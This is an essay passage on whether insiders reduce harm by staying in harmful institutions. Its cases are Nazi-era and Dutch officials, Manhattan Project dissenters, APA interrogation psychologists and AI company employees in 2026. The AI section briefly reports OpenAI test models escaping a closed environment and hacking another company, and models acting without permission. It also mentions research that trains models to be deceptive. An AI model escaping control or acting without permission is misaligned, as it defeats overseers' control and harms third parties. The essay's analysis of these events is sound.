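Luban's two cases show that staying can do some good, but not how often it does. He chose the two men because both had a plausible claim to have reduced the harm, and he says himself that neither was representative, so their cases are no guide to whether other officials should stay. Thousands of others did stay, and many may have resembled the colleagues Moltke described in his letters. He compared them to chameleons, who looked healthy in a healthy society and sick in a sick one.

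The harm from making the regime look normal is also hard to dismiss. Friedrich Reck-Malleczewen, a conservative who hated Hitler and followed events closely, wrote in his secret journal in July 1944 that Moltke and his class had covered for the regime's crimes for years. The accusation was unjust, because he knew nothing of Moltke's legal work. But if he mistook Moltke for a supporter, less critical Germans could easily have done the same. Luban judges that the good both men did far outweighed this effect. He may be right, but he can only estimate the effect, and people reassured by a respectable name would have left little evidence of it.

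### Dutch officials and their written instructions

The Netherlands is a broader test, because a whole civil service stayed on under German occupation and had written guidance on when to leave. *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering* (Bakker, 2020) describes this guidance, which the Dutch cabinet approved in May 1937 and sent secretly to ministries, provincial governors and the mayors of 1,054 municipalities. Most administrators consulted it only after the country had surrendered.

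The first of the 31 articles told officials to stay at their posts in the interest of the population and do their work as well as possible. This rule no longer applied if staying would benefit the enemy much more than their own people. Article 20 prohibited deportation on any substantial scale, whether to punish people, coerce them or put them to work elsewhere.

Many officials later complained that the instructions were vague, and the first article did leave a lot to judgement. Under the words "much more", an official could stay even if he thought the enemy gained somewhat more than the population did. The article also treated the population as a single group. A mayor who kept food and public services going for a whole town could believe the population benefited on balance, even while his staff listed the town's Jews for the Germans. Bakker argues that the instructions protected everyone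 in the country, and so rejects the excuse that they did not foresee measures against Jews.

Article 20 was much clearer, but the occupiers moved toward deportation in stages. In August 1940 they told the Interior Ministry to stop appointing and promoting Jews. Senior civil servants called secretaries-general had run the ministries since the government fled to England. They protested, then agreed to carry out the order, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies*. In January 1941 the Germans ordered Jews to register, and over the next eighteen months municipalities compiled lists of their Jewish residents. When trains began leaving for the death camps in July 1942, officials had already done much of the preparation, but had not yet done what their instructions most clearly forbade.

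Those who stayed could point to some benefits. According to an account reported by NL Times (2023), Dutch ministries tried to make the best of things for the population, each under several dozen German supervisors. Dutch civil servants and these supervisors together kept out pushy and incompetent members of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party. Lösener similarly argued that a zealot would replace him if he left, but the Dutch case has better evidence that such candidates existed. However, the supervisors helped exclude them because they valued competent Dutch staff, whose competence was also useful to the occupation.

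Dutch officials had less room to resist as the occupation went on. When the Germans began moving Jews from Zaandam, Hilversum and Arnhem to Amsterdam, the secretary-general of the Interior asked a senior SS officer what the Germans intended to do with them. He recorded the answer in a draft letter of protest, published by EHRI, a European network for Holocaust research. The officer told him to stop interfering and said the Germans would no longer discuss the "Jewish question" with the Dutch authorities, since they did not consider Jews to be Dutch. By then he could do little more for Jews from inside the government, but his ministry's work continued.

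Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the Netherlands for Hitler, understood how limited such protests were. Bakker quotes him telling Hitler that Dutch officials were tiresome, because they negotiated at length and their no was never final, but that in the end they did what one wanted.

Most local officials did not use whatever leeway they had. The historian Van Meurs, quoted by Radboud University, says that about 90 per cent of wartime administrators did little or nothing to protect Jewish citizens. He adds that those who refused to cooperate with deportations often lost their jobs, so a mayor who stayed in order to help might have had to choose between helping and keeping the post.

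### Did staying protect people?

The presence of experienced officials does not appear to have protected Jews in the Netherlands. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 27 per cent of the 140,000 people whom the Nazis counted as full Jews survived there, compared with 60 per cent in Belgium and 75 per cent in France. The historian Johan Blom attributes much of the difference to how well the Dutch bureaucracy worked. It had registered almost the whole population and issued identity cards that were hard to forge, and it carried out German measures thoroughly.

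These figures do not isolate the effect of officials staying. The SS and the Nazi Party had more power in the German administration of the Netherlands than in Belgium or France, and organised Dutch resistance developed only after most of the victims were dead. Officials in Belgium and France stayed too. Wouters compared mayors in all three countries and found that they all had to cooperate with the occupiers to some extent, and that local governments gradually became instruments of Nazi control.

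Survival also varied widely within the Netherlands, from 20 per cent in Drenthe to 56 per cent in Zeeland, although both provinces had the same ministries and registration system. Croes thinks historians should pay more attention to how much better the German security police were at finding hidden Jews in some districts than in others. The evidence strongly suggests that the officials' efficiency made the persecution easier, and it gives no support to the claim that their staying protected Jews as a group. But it does not prove that mass resignations would have saved more people, since the Germans might have put Dutch Nazis in the empty posts.

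The government in exile eventually tried to clarify the rule. Three senior officials who had lost their posts wrote a commentary on the instructions that expressly forbade any help with the persecution of the Jews, and the prime minister endorsed it on the radio in October 1943. Bakker finds that the commentary had no effect. The Germans deported another 16,000 Jews after the broadcasts, and the deportations continued until September 1944.

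After the war, the Dutch authorities opened about 30,000 files on public employees, and by April 1946 they had dismissed 10,558 employees. The only people they punished for carrying out anti-Jewish measures were a group of violent policemen. They dismissed K. J. Frederiks, the secretary-general of the Interior, because his conduct had weakened other people's resistance to the Germans, a reason close to Arendt's charge against those who stay. But they dismissed him honourably, partly because he had prevented much suffering by remaining in office. Bakker notes that they left the suffering of the Jews out of that calculation.

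## What did scientists and psychologists achieve by staying in harmful programmes?

Scientists and psychologists seldom have an official's power to delay or redraft an order, but they may have a different kind of influence if a programme depends on knowledge that few other people have. In the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, one physicist resigned on moral grounds, while others stayed and objected. People still disagree about whether it was wrong to bomb Japan, but readers can ask what the dissenters changed without settling that. After 2001, American psychologists helped to interrogate terrorism suspects, and their professional association argued that they kept the interrogations safe.

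### Joseph Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on the atomic bomb in Liverpool in 1939, after Germany had overrun Poland. He thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using such a weapon. In January 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that over dinner that March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany, and Rotblat felt he was betraying an ally.

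According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, the head of the British team told Rotblat in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. The interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, questioned the date because he thought nobody had known this until an Allied mission found direct evidence later that year. Rotblat was certain of the date because the news had led him to ask to leave the project, which he had joined only because he feared a German bomb.

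Security officers then accused Rotblat, in a thick dossier, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the project's secrets. He showed that much of it was fabricated, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Because his colleagues did not know his real reason, his departure gave them little cause to reconsider their own work. The project tested a bomb less than seven months later.

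Rotblat later listed the reasons colleagues had given for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until peacetime. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that these three groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

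These are one man's recollections after forty years, and he had disagreed with the people he was describing. But he did not claim to be better than they were, and said he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation. The scientists who postponed the debate also gave up much of their influence, because the Army needed them far less once it had a working bomb.

### The Franck Report

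The best-organised objections came from the project's laboratory in Chicago, where a committee of seven scientists led by the physicist James Franck completed a report for the government on 11 June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could neither keep the science secret nor monopolise the world's uranium. The committee believed a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for any agreement to prevent one. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. They did not rule out using it on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

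The Franck Report of June 1945 predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day to give it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes the cover note that the physicist Arthur Compton attached, in which he complained that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save and the warning its use would give the world. Stimson may never have seen the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

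The scientists with the best access to the government disagreed with the Chicago committee on the point that mattered most to it, the military use of the bomb. Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence formed the scientific panel of the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb and had already recommended using it without warning. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), dated 16 June, they recommended telling Russia, France and China beforehand that the United States had made progress on atomic weapons, but they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

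### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had helped start the project by drafting the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. He now tried to reach President Truman. In a cover letter of 4 July 1945, Szilard reminded colleagues that many people condemned Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and argued that scientists who kept silent would have less excuse.

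Szilard's early draft opposed any use of the bomb, but he softened it after colleagues objected. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, one day after the first test. In it, Szilard asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had knowingly refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

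Szilard and 69 others signed the petition in Chicago. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, 67 people signed a related text that asked for a demonstration of the bomb first. One of them, the biologist Howard Gest, later searched the archives. His *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* counts about 152 signatures on three versions, though he finds only 67 from Chicago on the final one. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explains that there were not more signatures because military authorities stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, and because at Los Alamos Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to pass it round, saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics.

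Colleagues pressed Szilard to use official channels, so on 19 July he gave the petition to Compton. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still in Europe, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

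Gest reproduces a 1946 War Department memorandum that explains why officials did not forward the objections of about 150 scientists. According to the memorandum, the proper authorities had already settled the question, and the scientists had adequate opportunity to express their views through the scientific panel. Officials therefore used the existence of a panel that favoured military use as a reason to withhold other scientists' objections.

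Officials also had evidence of wider doubts. In July 1945 Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported the views of 150 people at the laboratory:

| Preferred course | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 15 per cent |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 46 per cent |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender | 26 per cent |
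| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 11 per cent |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 2 per cent |

Nichols later added the first two rows and wrote that 61 per cent had favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. The second and third rows add up to 72 per cent who wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use.

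Better access might not have changed the outcome. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, sat on the Interim Committee and opposed using the bomb without warning. After resigning on 1 July, he met Truman and argued that an invasion of Japan would be unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the question carefully, and the plans did not change. Szilard said in 1960 that he had wanted the scientists' objections on record and had not expected to alter events.

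### What the dissenters did after the war

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, but his later campaigning reached many more people. He moved into medical physics, helped to set up the Atomic Scientists Association in Britain, and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy. His work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss the nuclear threat. Holdren notes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. The prize is good evidence that people took the campaign seriously, but it does not show how much the campaign reduced the danger.

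Rotblat could have done all of this without resigning. Rabinowitch stayed on the project, then edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which grew out of Franck's committee, until his death in 1973. Other former colleagues joined Rotblat at Pugwash. Rotblat said in the 1989 interview that for a long time he had not wanted to talk about his wartime work, and that he wrote his account only when the *Bulletin*'s editors pressed him. So for decades his resignation probably did little to inspire anyone else.

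The objections of those who stayed also became more useful once they could publish them. In 1946 Rabinowitch asked the government to declassify the Franck Report, as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes an officer who thought the purpose was to show that scientists had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. Censors still removed several passages, some of them purely political. As far as Wellerstein could make out, one deleted sentence expressed the fear that other nations would see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

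This gives Mara another reason to keep a dated record, even if her chief executive ignores her objections. Doing so may hurt her career, since few signers of Szilard's petition were able to continue in weapons work after the war.

### Psychologists as safety monitors

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to use "enhanced interrogation techniques", including waterboarding, stress positions and sleep deprivation. The Defense Department authorised similar techniques, but not waterboarding. James Mitchell, a psychologist under contract to the CIA, waterboarded detainees himself. Military psychologists supported interrogations at Guantanamo Bay.

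In June 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) convened a task force on whether its members could ethically assist in interrogations. After a three-day meeting, the task force concluded that they could, but that they were to take no part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and were to try to keep interrogations "safe, legal, ethical and effective". The APA's board declared an emergency and adopted the report as policy within a week.

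Supporters of this policy argued that psychologists protected detainees. People with complete control over others tend to treat them more and more harshly unless someone intervenes, a tendency psychologists call behavioural drift. The military already used psychologists to watch for it on courses that subject American troops to mock captivity. A psychologist at Guantanamo could do the same and warn an interrogator who was going too far, or tell his commander.

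In November 2014, after a journalist's book revived allegations that the APA had helped the government, the association hired the lawyer David Hoffman to investigate. His team reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. The *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015) accepts that psychologists might be among the best people to watch for interrogators drifting into harsher treatment. But the APA also expected them to help make the interrogation effective. A psychologist would have to restrain a colleague while helping him get information that both thought might prevent an attack. With no clear rule about what was too harsh, she could appeal only to her own judgement. On the training courses, by contrast, the troops had consented and nobody's safety depended on what they revealed. Hoffman's team called the argument for relying on psychologists as a safeguard "either naïve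 or intentionally disingenuous".

Medical records presented the same problem. Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist on the task force, wanted psychologists to have access to them so they would know, for example, if a detainee was diabetic before an interrogator gave him a candy bar. But the records could also reveal a phobia that an interrogator could exploit. The task force allowed access but prohibited harmful use. The APA could have limited psychologists to monitoring if safety had been the only purpose, but it did not.

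### What the Hoffman review found

Hoffman's team concluded that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's ethics rules no stricter than the department's own. The APA officials mainly wanted to please the department, which employed and funded many psychologists, but they also wanted good publicity and more work for the profession. The team found no evidence that they knew of the enhanced interrogation programme, but concluded that they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out more.

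Six of the task force's ten members were military or Defense Department psychologists. Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, wrote the report in close cooperation with Banks, who had helped draft the Army's policy. The phrase "safe, legal, ethical and effective" came from that draft.

Three members from outside the department wanted stricter rules. One of them, Michael Wessells, argued for using the Geneva Conventions' definitions, because the Justice Department had defined torture very narrowly. He also wanted the report to say which techniques were unacceptable. The other members and the APA's leaders rejected both proposals. Behnke promised that a casebook with specific examples would follow in four to six months, and the three accepted the report partly because of that promise.

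Wessells resigned in January 2006 because the APA had done nothing about the casebook. Five years later Behnke produced a 30-page document, which he planned to post online "quietly, very quietly". Meanwhile, the dissenters' approval helped the APA's leaders to defend the weak rules, though the dissenters had stayed in the hope of getting better ones. The leaders cited that approval as proof that the report was more than a Defense Department document.

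In June 2006 the Defense Department issued an instruction that favoured psychologists over psychiatrists for supporting interrogations. An assistant secretary of defense said the American Psychological Association's clear support had influenced this, since the American Psychiatric Association had not taken a similar position. The psychiatrists' caution therefore restrained the programme less than it might have, because psychologists were willing to do the work.

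The APA changed its rules slowly. Since 2002 its ethics code had allowed psychologists to follow a law or military order that conflicted with their ethical duties, if they had first tried to resolve the conflict. Critics called this a Nuremberg defence, although Hoffman's team found that the meaningful changes to the rule predated the September 2001 attacks. In 2005 the APA's governing council asked the ethics committee to consider adding a human rights limit. Behnke obstructed this for years, and the council did not get the amendment until February 2010. Psychologists can no longer use the rule to justify violating human rights.

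When the review appeared in July 2015, Social Science Space's *International Debate* (2015) quoted the APA's Susan McDaniel acknowledging "troubling instances of collusion". Her colleague Nadine Kaslow told Psychiatric News that she felt apologetic that the association had failed to listen to its critics. The APA then barred members from taking part in national security interrogations and from serving detainees in places such as Guantanamo. In January 2016 the Defense Department wrote to the association, asking it to consider several points about the ban.

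### The objections of those it criticised

Banks said he had been doing the opposite of enabling torture. The Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* records his complaint that the review resembled a "prosecutor's argument to the grand jury", meaning it presented one side of the case. Behnke told the investigators that the casebook had become unnecessary once the council began passing more specific resolutions, but they did not believe him because he had also worked to weaken those resolutions. Other defenders of the task force said its critics were recklessly damaging people's reputations.

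The review was limited because its investigators could not compel anyone to testify and had no security clearance. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues issued corrections to their *Independent Review Report* (2015) that September after receiving comments. The objection also has some merit for Guantanamo itself, because some psychologists there may have stopped abusive interrogations, and evidence about the association cannot show how often this happened.

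It is a much weaker objection to the finding of collusion, which relies heavily on emails from the time. Behnke regularly sent Banks draft APA statements for approval, and once told him that discretion about this was essential. Physicians for Human Rights' *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report* goes further and accuses the APA of helping to shield the torture programme when it should have acted as a safeguard.

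### Who could set limits or stop the work

Political and military leaders decided how to use the bomb, and no professional body could make rules for the physicists who built it. The psychologists had such a body in the APA, which wrote its own ethics code and would not have needed the Defense Department's permission to prohibit members from helping with sleep deprivation. Hoffman's team thought a stricter code might have pressed the department to change its methods, or might only have led it to employ fewer psychologists. Either way, the department could not have cited the APA's approval.

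The physicists also had less time to refuse than the psychologists did. They could withhold their labour while the bomb was unfinished, but by the time Szilard's petition was ready, the government could use the bomb without their consent. Interrogators needed a psychologist's help with each new detainee, so the profession could have withdrawn at any point. Mara's company likewise wants her team's tests before every release, so she can refuse each time, although the company can keep selling a model she has already approved.

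No expert in either case could order a halt. A psychologist at Guantanamo could object, but the commander made the decision, much as Mara's chief executive does.

In 2002 the Justice Department advised the CIA that causing mental harm was not torture if the interrogator had not intended severe mental pain, and that he could show his lack of intent by consulting experts. On that reasoning, a psychologist's advice could protect an interrogator from prosecution even if it did nothing for the detainee. Hoffman's team found no sign that APA officials had this protection in mind, and could not tell how much it mattered to the government.

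## What can employees change from inside an AI company?

Interrogators at Guantanamo relied on psychologists, who could have refused to help at any point. AI researchers have similar power if their employers can't easily do without them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that people who object inside an organisation are most effective when they can credibly threaten to leave. They don't have to state the threat if everyone understands it.

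Exit can weaken voice as well. Hirschman noticed that people who can easily leave often don't bother to argue, and that those who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. In his account, loyalty is useful because it keeps dissatisfied members arguing for a while before they leave.

Some invented numbers show when the threat works. Suppose a two-month delay would cost Mara's company $15 million, and losing all ten people on her team would cost it $60 million. A chief executive who thinks only about money will grant the delay if he thinks the chance of a walkout is above one in four. If only Mara would leave, at a cost of $6 million, he will let her go rather than accept the delay.

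An employee can also object successfully without a threat if she tells a leader something he wants to know. Mara's chief executive does not mind a takeover, so Mara would need the threat more often than someone who worked for a worried leader.

### What strengthens and weakens the threat

Few people can do advanced AI research, and companies compete to hire them, so recruits have some bargaining power before they start work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but it fits Hirschman's theory, since a company that loses applicants learns why only if somebody tells it.

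Employees also know things that outsiders don't, because they work with models before the public sees them. And they can act together, which matters in the example above because ten departures would persuade the chief executive and one would not.

Equity weakens employees' threat to quit, because staff usually receive part of their pay as shares that become theirs only if they stay for a set time. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Some people leave before their shares vest. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his would have, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. But a chief executive can reasonably guess that most employees won't give up their equity.

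Secrecy makes it harder to gather support. An employee who is not allowed to discuss a finding outside her team cannot easily find out who else would resign over it. She may also be unable to use her work elsewhere. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that a researcher whose company develops an important safety insight might be under a strict agreement not to take it outside the company.

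AI may weaken employees' leverage more than anything else does. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI took over half of what Mara's team does, losing the team would cost $30 million instead of $60 million, and the chief executive would give in only if he thought a walkout more likely than not. For a time AI could instead increase employees' leverage, because a researcher who directs many AI agents may be harder to replace than one who writes her own code. That seems unlikely to last if AI learns to direct the research too.

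### Karnofsky's case for working inside

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview that July, he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that a company at the frontier can reduce the danger in ways nobody else can.

Employees can develop safety measures so cheap that competitors will copy them. Karnofsky compared this with a campaign Open Philanthropy had funded to persuade grocers and fast-food chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Companies agreed quickly because the change cost them little, and he thought they had kept perhaps half of their pledges or more. He was content to improve a bad situation without fully fixing it. But the pressure came from protesters outside the companies, so the example supports outside campaigners at least as well as it supports employees.

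A company can also try out policies that regulators might later make compulsory, but it can drop a voluntary policy before any regulator adopts it. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its responsible scaling policy, which had influenced rival companies, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Defenders of the revised policy reply that it requires the company to disclose more about its models' risks and sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep those risks low.

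Finally, a company with powerful models can study them and publish what it finds. For example, researchers can train a model to be deceptive and then test whether their methods detect the deception. This is the strongest of Karnofsky's arguments, because the evidence is useful even to people who want the company to stop.

Karnofsky thinks too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, so he rejects the idea that they all want to slow down and are only afraid to go first. He said rivals would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, and progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. His wife co-founded Anthropic and he has a large financial stake in it, so he can't claim to be impartial.

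Nearly everything he recommends is work that Anthropic's leaders already want done. His argument therefore gives someone a reason to join a company whose leaders agree with her, but less help in changing the minds of leaders who don't. Mara could still use the part about measures that take very few resources, because an indifferent chief executive has little reason to refuse them.

### Carlsmith's doubts, and the replies

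The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In explaining his decision, he said he thought the technology AI companies were building had at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought the benefits did not justify the risk. In his view, the only viable excuse for building superintelligence was that somebody else would, and a wiser world would not allow any of the companies to try.

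He went anyway, because he thought the work suited him and might matter a great deal. He believed Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. But he did not think his decision depended on that, since a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He was wary of hopes that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

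Carlsmith also negotiated his freedom to speak. He needs the company's approval to publish about his work there, but may otherwise write what he likes about AI in his own name, provided he keeps its communications staff informed. He said losing the ability to write would be a strong reason to leave. These terms are much better than those Mara's chief executive offered her, and Carlsmith got them before he joined, when he could still turn down the job.

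Several readers objected to Carlsmith's accepting equity. One argued that someone who judges whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if they find it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question open, partly because he could give money away and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and family.

An Anthropic employee replied that he never noticed his shares affecting what he argued for, and that his friends, his status and his wish not to hurt people's feelings probably biased him more. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee's point about friends is a good one, but that bias adds to the one from his shares. He also mentioned that Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares to charity, at three to one for some early staff. So even an employee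 who wants no money for himself has reason to hope that the share price rises.

Readers also asked when Anthropic ought to drop out of the race. Carlsmith thought it might need to at some point, and wished he were more confident that it would. Karnofsky, asked a similar question, said he would want no part in a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what stopping would achieve. That is sensible, but a company in a race can nearly always answer that stopping would achieve nothing.

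80,000 Hours is divided on whether to take such jobs, and summarises its advice as "it's complicated". It values some safety jobs highly but warns against work that mainly speeds up the development of the most powerful systems. It does not think the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions should be a big reason for joining. An employee might help act as the company's conscience, but her complaints will often make no difference and could backfire. Some critics think this advice has still sent too many conscientious people into the companies and left universities with too few independent experts.

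### Pacing the Frontier

Looking at what insiders have tried makes it easier to judge what they have achieved. They may change a company's practices, meaning how it tests, secures or releases its models. They may delay a decision. They may also change the company's direction, meaning what it builds, for whom, or under whose control.

The largest attempt began on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a closed environment and hacked another company. The statement had 1,171 signatures by 29 July and later more than 1,300. The employees warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that the resulting systems could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international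 effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement's signers asked only for the option of slowing down later. Some signers wanted more. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this had been the statement's intent.

The signers had a good reason to address the government. If each company keeps going because the others do, no employer can solve the problem alone, and competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together. But as a result, the signers asked nothing of their employers in the statement, though John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, added in a comment that he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily before the government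 got involved.

Many of the signers were senior figures, including Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The senior names made the statement hard for politicians to dismiss, but they also made it less of a challenge to the companies, because employees who sign alongside their chief executive are not threatening to quit.

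The statement is also evidence against part of Karnofsky's argument. A year earlier he had doubted that many people in the race wanted to slow down, and now senior scientists at four leading companies were asking for the means to do it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described the dilemma that Karnofsky had denied when he wrote beside his signature that going slower would help but that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Karnofsky could still reply that signing requires little sacrifice, and that a race can continue as long as one or two companies want it to.

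### What followed by December 2026

About a week after the statement, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters outside the companies, responded with tentative proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. Nolan reports that, partly in response to growing concern among staff, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But on 28 August, a month after the statement appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

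In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), borrowed the employees' phrase for an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises and report incidents. The first evaluators had started work by November. Other major developers backed his call, but White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers divided.

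It is hard to say how much of this the employees caused. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because OpenAI's escaped models had shown what could go wrong. He did not cite pressure from his staff. He had signed the statement himself, so it may have expressed a view he already held. The employees probably made it easier for him to say so, because he could point to support at rival companies.

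On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to strengthen its internal controls, hire external auditors and have a board committee review the results. The accord was voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

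These steps may help with oversight, but none of them slows AI development. In November Amodei was still outlining what a law might contain, including speed limits to stop AI from improving itself unchecked. By December the employees still did not have the international effort they had asked for, and the US government had set no binding limit on the pace of development.

### Warning the public without resigning

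In September 2026, when Coxon resigned and said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly backed him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence do what people intend, and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marks wrote that developers could nudge AI towards better behaviour, but not reliably. He said he stayed because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely.

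Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated resignations or mass statements at leading AI companies since 2023, and described the support of serving staff as one of the things that made this one different. A former employee may be bitter or out of date, but Hubinger still worked for the company whose plans he was criticising, and led its work in the field. Sceptics replied that talk of extinction makes a company's products sound powerful and raises its value. That doesn't fit Hubinger's remark well, because he was in charge of making the product safe and admitted that he had no plan, and such an admission seldom makes investors pay more.

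The warnings reached a large audience, but no change of practice can be traced to them. The Pentagon rejected the claim of extinction risk. Amodei's essay appeared the same month but did not cite the warnings as a reason. The warnings did show that senior staff at Anthropic had considerable freedom to speak, and that others could follow their example. A junior employee, or one at a less tolerant company, might be punished for doing the same.

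### Google and Project Maven

Employees had more direct success at Google in 2018. The company had agreed to help the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, in a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

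The protesters had made a specific demand that Google could grant, and the contract was small for a company of its size. In the terms of Mara's example, Google had much less to lose by giving in than by losing scarce engineers. But the protesters did not stop the military from getting what it wanted, because Project Maven continued with other contractors, as someone who believes in replaceability would have predicted.

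The pledge did not last either. By the end of 2022 Google had won a share of a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against its work for the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, and two executives explained that democracies should lead in a global competition for AI. Keeping the pledge in place for almost seven years was an achievement for the protest, but employees had no way to enforce it once the company's leaders no longer wanted it.

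### The revolt at OpenAI

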